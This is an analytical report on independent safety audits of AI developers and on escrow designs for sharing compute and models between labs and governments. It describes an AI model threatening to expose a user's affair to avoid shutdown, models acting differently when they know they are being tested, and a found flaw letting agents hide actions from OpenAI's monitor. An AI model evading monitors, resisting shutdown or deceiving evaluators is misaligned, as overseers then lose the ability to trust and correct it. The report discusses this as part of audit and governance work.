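Critics mostly object that these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Ordinary employees can do both. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it doesn't meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which sets a much lower standard, and didn't mention Altman's promise.

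OpenAI's November pilot falls short of the September pledge, at least in Transluce's case. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Its statement is more credible than most of the criticism because Transluce negotiated the terms and has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, because Altman set no deadline. For the same reason, nobody could say in May 2024 whether OpenAI had broken its 20% compute pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that relies on "broader and deeper" access, though they haven't agreed the details. If that assessment brings access close to an employee's, OpenAI will be able to describe the pilot as a first step towards fulfilling the pledge.

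### Making access checkable

"Employee-like" is a poor specification because employees, from a receptionist to the head of safety research, have different access. In its October proposal, METR was more precise and asked for access comparable to what "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". A certifier could check this by identifying an OpenAI researcher who does similar work, listing the systems, data and colleagues that this person can reach without special permission, and comparing the list with the assessor's. If the researcher can open 40 relevant systems and the assessor can open 12, the parties can argue about each of the other 28 separately.

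Slow approvals can also limit an assessment. An assessor who waits two weeks for each approval in a six-week pilot has time for only three requests in a row. The terms could set a deadline for answering requests and extend the assessment by any days lost to delay.

Transluce has arranged a simple form of delivery record. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will be able to see refusals, which they couldn't with OpenAI's compute pledge. But the record won't include anything Transluce didn't know to ask for. This is one reason assessors want to talk freely to staff, who can tell them that a relevant dataset or earlier incident exists.

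### The dismissed safety staff

OpenAI has also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that "employee-like access" had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

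Korbak had worked with outside evaluators and knew what they needed, so his view of the access terms is well informed. He was also writing about OpenAI after it had dismissed him. His job and later criticism do not establish why it did so, and the dispute over the dismissals is separate from whether the access terms meet Altman's pledge.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could still affect the audits, because employees who see that the evaluators' main contact has lost his job may say less. Apollo's rules also require its assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who contacts them but isn't on the approved list, so an employee can't warn Apollo this way without the company knowing.

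### How the terms compare with the evaluators' own conditions

Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. It sets five conditions, which neither company's arrangement fully meets.

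| Condition | Transluce at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, full editorial control, and no other significant business with the developer | No payment; Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions | A joint business group already exists, and Anthropic pays |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | One of four assessors | Named first; Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits |
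| Open methods and terms, unfiltered contact with the board, and narrow, time-limited redactions | Terms are public; the board committee gets the full report; redactions can cover any non-public information | Anthropic says that reporting standards are unsettled |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | None among the terms that Transluce lists | Funding comes from the company under assessment |
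| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees doing similar work | Not employee-like, by Transluce's own account | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce looks better on independence, and Anthropic's with Accenture looks better on promised access, but having one advantage each doesn't make them equally good. An evaluator with wide access might see a serious problem but describe it gently to protect a valuable business relationship, while an evaluator with no such relationship might never see the problem because its access is too narrow.

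The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important limit in Transluce's terms. Both companies' failures that summer happened during testing, before any customer was involved, and a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before release. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but only OpenAI's board committee, not the public, will learn the results.

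### After a bad finding

In an earlier exercise, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Another might have let the company's Codex coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

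OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators were not allowed to disclose where it had done so. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

The November terms improve on this somewhat. Apollo and Transluce can say publicly when redactions have affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings.

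The terms Transluce has published don't require OpenAI to act on those findings. OpenAI could keep using a safety test even after the committee read that it misses most deceptive behaviour. The White House accord calls for internal teams to address the risks that assessments identify and for an independent board committee to oversee the response, but it sets no penalty for failing to do so. In Gujarat, honest reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where a regulator was likely to act on them, and so far no regulator has an equivalent role in these agreements.

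It is sensible to give a company time to fix a weakness before publishing it, because an early report could help attackers. But the assessor should then retest the system. They could return after, say, 60 days, repeat the successful attack along with a few variations, and publish whether it still worked. A few days of retesting would add little to the original work, and readers wouldn't have to take the company's word that the weakness was fixed.

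### Who should pay

Before any of these pledges, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argued in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors' funding was too fragile. Many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on one client. Their staff may also own shares in a company they assess, or hope to work there later. The paper cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored wrongdoing there before the energy company collapsed in the early 2000s.

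The pressure on an assessor can easily exceed the fee for a single report. Suppose that it earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If a damaging report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, honesty has an expected cost of 0.3 × $8 million, or $2.4 million. (These figures are invented.)

Koivula and Tlaie would replace these contracts with a common fund. Large developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution Koivula and Tlaie estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set qualifications for assessors, and choose and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would be punished. The Gujarat reform also stopped plants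 from choosing and paying their own auditors.

The base for the contribution would need a precise definition. A company could dispute which data centres are "related to" general-purpose AI, just as people could dispute which chips counted towards OpenAI's 20% pledge. Total capital spending would be an easier base to check, because listed companies publish it. The developers would also share an interest in lenient assessors, so a fund that they could jointly shrink or close wouldn't be fully independent. Paying several years' contributions in advance would make it more independent.

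Philanthropy is the main alternative at present, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient. It allows Transluce to work at OpenAI without a fee, and Anthropic has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion in AI safety over five years, a much larger sum, but this would not make Accenture any less dependent on Anthropic.

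An assessor with secure funding still needs the developer's permission to come back. Transluce hopes for wider access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Pooled fees alone can't remove that pressure. The developer would also have to commit in advance to a second round of access that it couldn't cancel for disliking the first report.

### What California law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, requires AI developers to disclose some information about outside assessment. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier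 model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved.

This Act prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how it manages them, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't require the developer to hire an auditor. A developer that exaggerated its audits could therefore face more legal trouble than one that admitted to having very few.

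In November 2026 California also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. A state that sues can ask a court to order a company to produce documents and testimony, while an embedded evaluator must rely on the agreement it signed.

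### What an assessor can certify

Apollo's assessment of OpenAI starts from four stated claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

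Testing stated claims lets readers see which claim failed and on what evidence, which a general verdict on whether a company is "safe" does not. But some of these claims can be confirmed more fully than others, and the first three depend partly on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, clean records are weaker evidence that nothing happened.

Apollo could test the third claim by reading 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use. If it found no subversion, the sampling formula used for compute logs would let it be 95% confident that subversion occurred in fewer than 0.1% of all such records. If OpenAI's models completed a million tasks, that limit would still allow up to 1,000 incidents. If reviewers recognised only half of the incidents they read, the limit would double to 2,000. The calculation wouldn't apply if OpenAI chose the records.

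The second claim has a different weakness, which is that a model that recognises a test could pass it and still misbehave in ordinary use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI that found models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. To test the fourth claim, Apollo could plant known examples of suspicious reasoning and count how many the monitors catch, though this would measure detection only for the kinds of reasoning Apollo thought to plant.

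An audit that finds a flaw provides much stronger evidence than one that finds none. METR and Redwood needed only one working exploit to show that OpenAI's monitoring was flawed. If two researchers had found nothing in three weeks, that would have been fairly weak evidence about what a determined agent could do.

Evaluators acknowledge these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that results are very hard to generalize beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results vary more when several agents interact. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood acknowledged a lack of good approaches for understanding groups of agents. His team had about six days on site and so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents,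 whose output he described as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

Developers have similar doubts. An Anthropic research post of 13 November 2026, quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, warned that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Reordering the answers in a multiple-choice test can change the results. Single-prompt tests can miss harm that develops over a long conversation. A model that refuses every question about suicide can score well while failing people who need help.

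Tests for hidden misbehaviour have drawn particular criticism. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had deliberately closed off its other options until it did so. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended such demonstrations as a way to show people what the risks look like. They show what a model can do under pressure but don't measure how often it would do so in normal use.

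A contract that released money when an assessor declared a model "safe" would therefore depend on a judgement that assessors say they can't make reliably. They can certify narrower facts with much more confidence, such as whether they received the promised access, whether a named version of a model passed an agreed test, or whether a known exploit still works after a repair.

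## Designs for sharing among AI developers and governments

Narrow facts of this kind are enough to run an escrow, so developers and governments could already use one for some AI resources. A limited search found no such scheme in operation, but it did not look separately for compute pools, safety funds or shared-tool programmes, so it may have missed one.

### Proposals on paper

Patell and Guest (2026) make the most explicit proposal in *Demonstrating Restraint*, though it concerns a much bigger promise than delivering compute. The United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke a promise never to use very powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. This is one of the ways they suggest to make the promise convincing to rivals, who might otherwise attack before the United States had built such a system.

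The assets could be money, but Patell and Guest prefer compute. The United States would place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and would keep using them remotely. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest credit a similar idea to Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They call the mechanism speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

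Other proposals would use hardware as the neutral party. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests adding secure devices to AI chips to check and enforce agreed rules without revealing secrets. The devices would have to resist tampering by governments. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, some experts expect that developing hardware that satisfies rival states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

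*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a rule requiring leading states to share their models, and concludes that this would be technically difficult without a third party acting much like an escrow provider. It also discusses a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could switch off much of the others' AI compute by withholding an operating licence. States would rarely use the veto, but it would give those that had fallen behind some leverage to ask for a slowdown or for shared technology.

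*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that hard commitments to share the benefits of AI are probably infeasible for technical reasons. It also mentions softer commitments, such as a developer setting aside compute or a quota of model use for others, and lists their cost as a question for research.

Governments already share some safety tools without placing them in escrow. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that an international network of government AI safety institutes ran a joint testing exercise using two members' software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. These governments were on good terms and test software is easy to copy, so they had little need for escrow.

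### What rivals could share at acceptable risk

Bucknall and colleagues examine joint work between less friendly parties. They consider the risks that it might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then compare four areas of safety work.

| Area | Example | A main danger |
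|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Ways to prove how much compute a training run used | One side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States bend the standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Shared compute or research software | A party uses it to build more capable or harmful AI |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model could help build weapons | The tests reveal sensitive security information |

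They judge verification research and protocols to be the easier areas, though they don't advise against the other two. Their ranking considers only risk, not how much good each kind of sharing would do. For example, a common definition of an incident is safe to share partly because it contains so little information.

Compute is in the harder group because the same chips can run a safety experiment or train a more dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues think a shared system is unlikely to give a rival a large advantage that goes unnoticed, since every party can see what happens on it. This seems right for work done on the shared machines, but researchers can also use what they learn at their own organizations. Safety research can also improve capabilities. For instance, training models on human feedback began as a safety method and also made them more useful.

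To deal with hidden flaws, they propose developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders who find mistakes. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. Its members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the observed country can inspect them before take-off. The parties agree before an inspection how much the inspector can see, and a government would want the same kind of agreement before letting a rival test its models.

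### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese scientists already work together often. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers working on AI safety. Their governments have cooperated much less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

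In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote that it would be in November. The announcements also use different names, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI".

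The American aims are modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Even the alerts will take some work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

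Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the United States had not yet published its own account.

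None of these commitments involves a deposit or a certifier. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods involve protocols, an area Bucknall and colleagues consider easier. Sharing compute looks further away than it did in September. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Similar rules could restrict any design that relies on using chips remotely in a third country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

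### Illustration 1: a common pool of compute

In a hypothetical design with invented figures, three laboratories each promise 10 million chip-hours a year to outside safety researchers. Each hour costs the laboratory that supplies it $2 and makes possible research worth $1 to each of the three. If all three deliver, each spends $20 million a year and gets research worth $30 million, a net gain of $10 million. The proportions are the same as in the earlier three-laboratory example, with one unit worth $2 million.

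| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit of delivery | One hour on a named type of chip, in a connected block of at least 1,000 chips that runs an agreed test job at an agreed speed |
| Instalments | 2.5 million hours a quarter from each laboratory, or about 1,140 chips running without a break |
| Deposit | $8 million a quarter from each laboratory, held by a bank; the bank returns everything if any of the three fails to pay |
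| Certifier | A technical body drawn by lot, with a fixed fee from a common fund, which submits test jobs at random times and checks usage records |
| Back-check | A second body repeats a sample of the tests at every laboratory, every quarter |
| Failure | The laboratory loses $3.20 for each missing hour, but only for hours that both bodies find missing |
| Appeal | The laboratory has 14 days to object; three arbitrators decide within 30 days while the bank keeps the money |
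| Late delivery | The laboratory can make up missing hours within 60 days, at 1.25 hours for each hour owed |
| Forfeited money | It first buys replacement hours for the same researchers; any surplus goes to a cause that no laboratory controls |

The unit includes the size of the block because a thousand chips scattered across ten buildings can't do the same work as a thousand connected ones. An independent panel would choose the research projects, because otherwise each laboratory could direct its hours to work that helped its products.

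The deposit has to deter two kinds of failure. A laboratory that has the chips but keeps them saves $2.5 million a quarter, which is the $5 million cost of supplying them minus its own share of the benefit. A laboratory that joins with no chips to spare gets $5 million of benefit from the other two. Suppose each body detects a failure 80% of the time and wrongly fails an honest laboratory 10% of the time, with independent errors. Both will then detect a real failure 64% of the time. With an $8 million deposit, a laboratory that delivers nothing can expect to lose $5.12 million, just enough to deter one from joining with no chips to spare.

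Requiring both bodies to agree would miss more failures to deliver, but it would protect honest laboratories much better. With 12 decisions a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when everybody delivered would fall from 72% with one certifier to 11% with two, before any appeal. The second body would also show whether the first was reporting honestly, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. If the two together cost $150,000 per decision, checking would cost $1.8 million a year, or 3% of the cost of the compute.

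Charging for each missing hour means that a laboratory does not lose its whole deposit over a small shortfall. The charge still deters laboratories from withholding some of their hours, since each hour withheld saves $1 but brings an expected loss of about $2.05. A laboratory that delivered nothing would forfeit $8 million. Replacing its 2.5 million hours at $2 each would cost $5 million, if the fund could find a seller.

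Lateness needs its own penalty because chips tend to get cheaper. A laboratory might rent out an hour of chip time for $2 today and supply a replacement next quarter for $1.80, gaining 20 cents by being late. If it had to supply 1.25 hours instead, the replacement would cost $2.25 and it would lose 25 cents. This rule also lets a laboratory whose own supplier was late recover without forfeiting anything.

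The benefit figure is probably the weakest part. Each laboratory has to believe that outsiders' research is worth half the cost of the compute, and no auditor can measure the value of that research. If a laboratory valued it at only 60 cents an hour, it would be spending $20 million for research it considered worth $18 million, so it would decline to join.

### Illustration 2: a swap between two governments

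In the second design, two governments each want to test the other's most capable AI model before its release. Nobody can recall weights once a recipient has them, so neither government will send a copy to the other's territory, and they agree to test the models in a data centre in a third country.

**Custody.** The two governments build and guard the data centre together, an option that the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists for highly sensitive computing. Each government installs 10,000 of its own chips as a deposit and keeps using them remotely for ordinary work. At $30,000 per chip, each deposit is worth $300 million. The models run on separate, sealed machines. A neutral operator runs the building, but a different body certifies each step.

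The host country signs an agreement with each government that protects the chips, weights and money from seizure by courts, creditors and its own agencies. The only exception is forfeiture ordered by an agreed tribunal under the terms of the exchange. The Netherlands gave the money in the Security Account similar protection. Each government also needs a legal right to deposit the model, because a private company probably owns it.

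**Order of steps.** The items that can be returned move first:

1. The governments agree on every test, and each registers the fingerprint of its model.
2. Both install their chips, and inspectors from each side confirm the number.
3. Each sends its weights in encrypted form and keeps the key. The operator checks the files against the fingerprints.
4. Once the certifier confirms that both files are in place, each government enters its key into the sealed machine that holds its own model.
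5. Testing goes in rounds, with 50 tests of each model. The operator releases both sets of results at the same moment.
6. After the last round, the machines erase the models. The chips stay for another 12 months and then go home, unless the tribunal has found a breach.

Before step 4, either government can withdraw with 72 hours' notice and take everything back, much as in the Algiers procedure. From step 4 on, it can withdraw only between rounds. The operator then erases both models, but the chips still stay for 12 months, so a government can't avoid forfeiture by withdrawing just before it cheats.

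The two governments exchange results in rounds. Neither risks much by going first, because it is never owed more than one round of results. The weights stay in a jointly guarded building, although both governments have to trust the machines there. Joint guards make a physical attack harder, but they would help less against a flaw that one side had built into its chips before delivery.

A government could also register a well-behaved model and use a different one at home. Comparing the two models' answers could reveal the substitution, but this is much harder to do for a secret military system than for a public service.

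A powerful government could also press the host to withhold the chips or hand them over, whatever the agreement requires. The rules of 16 November create a more immediate problem for the United States and China, because China would need American permission to use advanced American chips in the data centre. The United States could refuse that permission or withdraw it later, as happened with Iran's access to its money in Qatar.

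### When the prize is larger than any deposit

Both designs assume that cheating brings a limited gain. Patell and Guest describe the "power shift problem", which arises when the gain is enormous. A state that acquired very powerful AI far ahead of its rivals might be able to dominate them, and might also become so rich that a deposit which looks huge today would seem trivial. A state with aggressive plans could pay the deposit, behave well until it had the decisive system, and then accept losing the deposit.

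Burning money to prove good intentions would be even less useful. An aggressive state gains at least as much as a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm, so it would be willing to burn just as much. A deposit works better because a state loses it only by breaking its promise, but it still has to be large enough to deter the state from doing so.

How large can be worked out by extending the earlier three-laboratory arithmetic. (This calculation is the text's own and not a published result.) Keep the pool's benefit to each party at 5, but raise the extra gain from diverting the resource from 5 to 500. Let d be the deposit, f the false alarm rate, and 0.8 the detection rate. A party delivers if

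(0.8 − f)d > 500,

and it is willing to join if

fd < 5.

Both conditions can hold only if f is below 4/505, or about 0.8%. Near that limit, the deposit must exceed roughly 630. The next table repeats the calculation for other prizes. The last column assumes that locking up money costs its owner 5% a year after interest.

| Extra gain from diversion | False alarm rate must stay below | Deposit must exceed, with no false alarms | Yearly cost of locking up the deposit |
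|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 6.25 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 7.3% | 62.5 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 0.8% | 625 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 0.08% | 6,250 | 313 |

At a prize of 500, locking up the money for a year costs about six times the benefit of the pool, so no party would join even if the certifier never made a mistake.

A false alarm rate below 0.8% would also be hard to demonstrate. The certifier would need about 380 correct decisions in a row about honest parties to show it with 95% confidence. The compute pool makes 12 decisions a year, so this would take more than 31 years of real cases. Practice cases could shorten the wait if they resembled the real ones.

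The objection is much stronger for governments than for the pool in the first illustration. A prize of 500 units there would be $1 billion, and a developer could hardly turn 1,140 chips into a lead worth that much. The objection would apply to the pool only if the developers committed a large share of their chips. In the second illustration, $300 million of chips might deter a government from faking a test result, but it would not stop one that expected to gain lasting military superiority.

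However, nobody knows whether such a prize exists. Patell and Guest stress that a decisive advantage may not be technically possible and that a government may not expect to get one. If a party sees a 10% chance of gaining 500 and otherwise gains nothing, its expected prize is 50, and the permitted false alarm rate is 7.3% instead of 0.8%. A government can also change its mind as it gets closer to success, so a deposit based on its current doubts may be too small later. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow over time.

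### Instalments, chips as deposits and remote access

Smaller instalments reduce the money at stake but leave the certifier's task just as hard. If the parties divide the exchange into ten equal steps, each step has a benefit of 0.5 and a prize of 50, and the deposit falls to about 63. The false alarm rate must still stay below 0.8%, because the prize is still a hundred times the benefit.

Instalments can even make things worse if the gain from cheating can't be split across steps. Suppose a party can gain the whole 500 by diverting its resources at the last step. It would then need a deposit of 625, but would have only 0.5 left to gain from honesty, so the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.08%. Instalments therefore suit a flow of research compute better than a promise never to run one decisive training job.

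It helps more to require two independent bodies to agree before the party forfeits its deposit, which lets each body have a false alarm rate of up to about 8% at a prize of 500. The minimum deposit rises to around 790, because some violations now go unpunished. But two bodies that use the same faulty software or read the same unclear contract will often make the same mistake, so the improvement could be much smaller.

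Chips have an important advantage over cash as a deposit because the owner can keep using them, which removes most of the cost of locking up the deposit. This also helps with a timing problem that Patell and Guest identify. If the holder returns a cash deposit on a fixed date, a patient state can wait until then and break its promise afterward. But a state might leave chips abroad indefinitely if it could still use them.

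Placing some of a country's chips in foreign custody also slightly reduces what it could gain from a secret training run. If 40% of the chips were held abroad, a run that would take three months with all of them would take about five, and other governments would have two more months to notice. This assumes that the host would stop the forbidden work on the chips in its custody, which it could do only if it could recognise that work or cut the connection in time.

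Patell and Guest acknowledge that a state with powerful AI might take its chips back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack, so the attacker would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time. This makes seizure harder, but a state on the verge of dominating its rivals may not care much about old chips. Patell and Guest suggest that some resources, such as prized historical artefacts, would stay scarce even in a very rich world. It is hard to imagine a government putting enough of its national treasures at risk, or a successor government feeling bound by the threat of losing them.

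Remote access reduces what a party can gain from misuse. A party that can only query a model in a guarded building can misuse it for a while, but can't take it away. If this cuts the gain from misuse from 500 to 20, the false alarm limit rises to 16%. With false alarms at 5%, any deposit between about 27 and 100 would work. For most exchanges of models this is the best of the replies, since it relies less on a perfect certifier or a very large deposit. Its drawback is that the recipient depends on whoever controls the connection. It also doesn't stop a developer or government from misusing resources it never put into the exchange.

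### Binding law

A law can require developers to accept checks whether or not they expect to benefit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty between governments and argues that AI developers should expect the security and governance audits common in other high-risk industries.

If the law requires companies to take part, fd doesn't need to be below 5, so deterrence is possible even when the certifier has a false alarm rate of 10%. But the penalty would have to exceed 714. That would be unfair to an honest company, which would expect to lose about 71 to mistaken penalties and would have every reason to fight the law or move abroad.

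Regulators can also stop violations directly rather than rely on fines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check for this notice before giving them access. The Board considers this technically feasible. A developer might avoid the check by renting chips in a country without such a rule, or by training in its own data centres if the law didn't cover them.

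Law between governments depends on the willingness that escrow is meant to replace. Scher and Thiergart assume that their verification methods would be used only once there was substantial political will among the major powers. They also point out that a country might break an agreement anyway, because the developer of a more capable system gets most of the benefits while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, so a binding treaty does not look close.

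### Repeated dealing

Parties that expect to deal with each other for many years may not need a deposit. In the three-laboratory example, cheating brings a one-time extra gain of 5, while each future year of cooperation brings 5. If a laboratory values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, all future cooperation is worth 45 to it today. Fear of exclusion from the pool is then enough to keep it honest, as long as the others can see what it does.

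If the prize were 500, the laboratory would have to value next year's gains at more than 99% of this year's. Few companies or elected governments are that patient. Patell and Guest add that a state with a decisive advantage might stop depending on other countries, so it would have little reason to protect its reputation. Repeated dealing therefore works best in the ordinary exchanges where a small deposit would also work but cost more. New partners have no record to lose, so they could start with deposits and reduce them after a few successful years.

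### Sharing without conditions

Sometimes a supplier benefits simply because its rival is safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. The United States didn't need a certifier or anything in return.

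In terms of the public goods game, the supplier here benefits more from its own contribution than the contribution costs. This should be fairly common for safety tools and research findings, which cost little to copy. If a method for detecting deceptive behaviour took $10 million to develop and $100,000 to document for others, sharing it would be worthwhile as long as the developer valued its rivals' use of it at more than $100,000. Waiting for the rivals to offer something in return would delay that benefit.

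When a tool also makes models more capable, a developer deciding whether to share it has to consider how much it would help competitors. Free sharing doesn't suit compute either, because the supplier loses what it gives away. Free sharing also provides no way to check whether China and the United States have reported every serious incident through their new channel.
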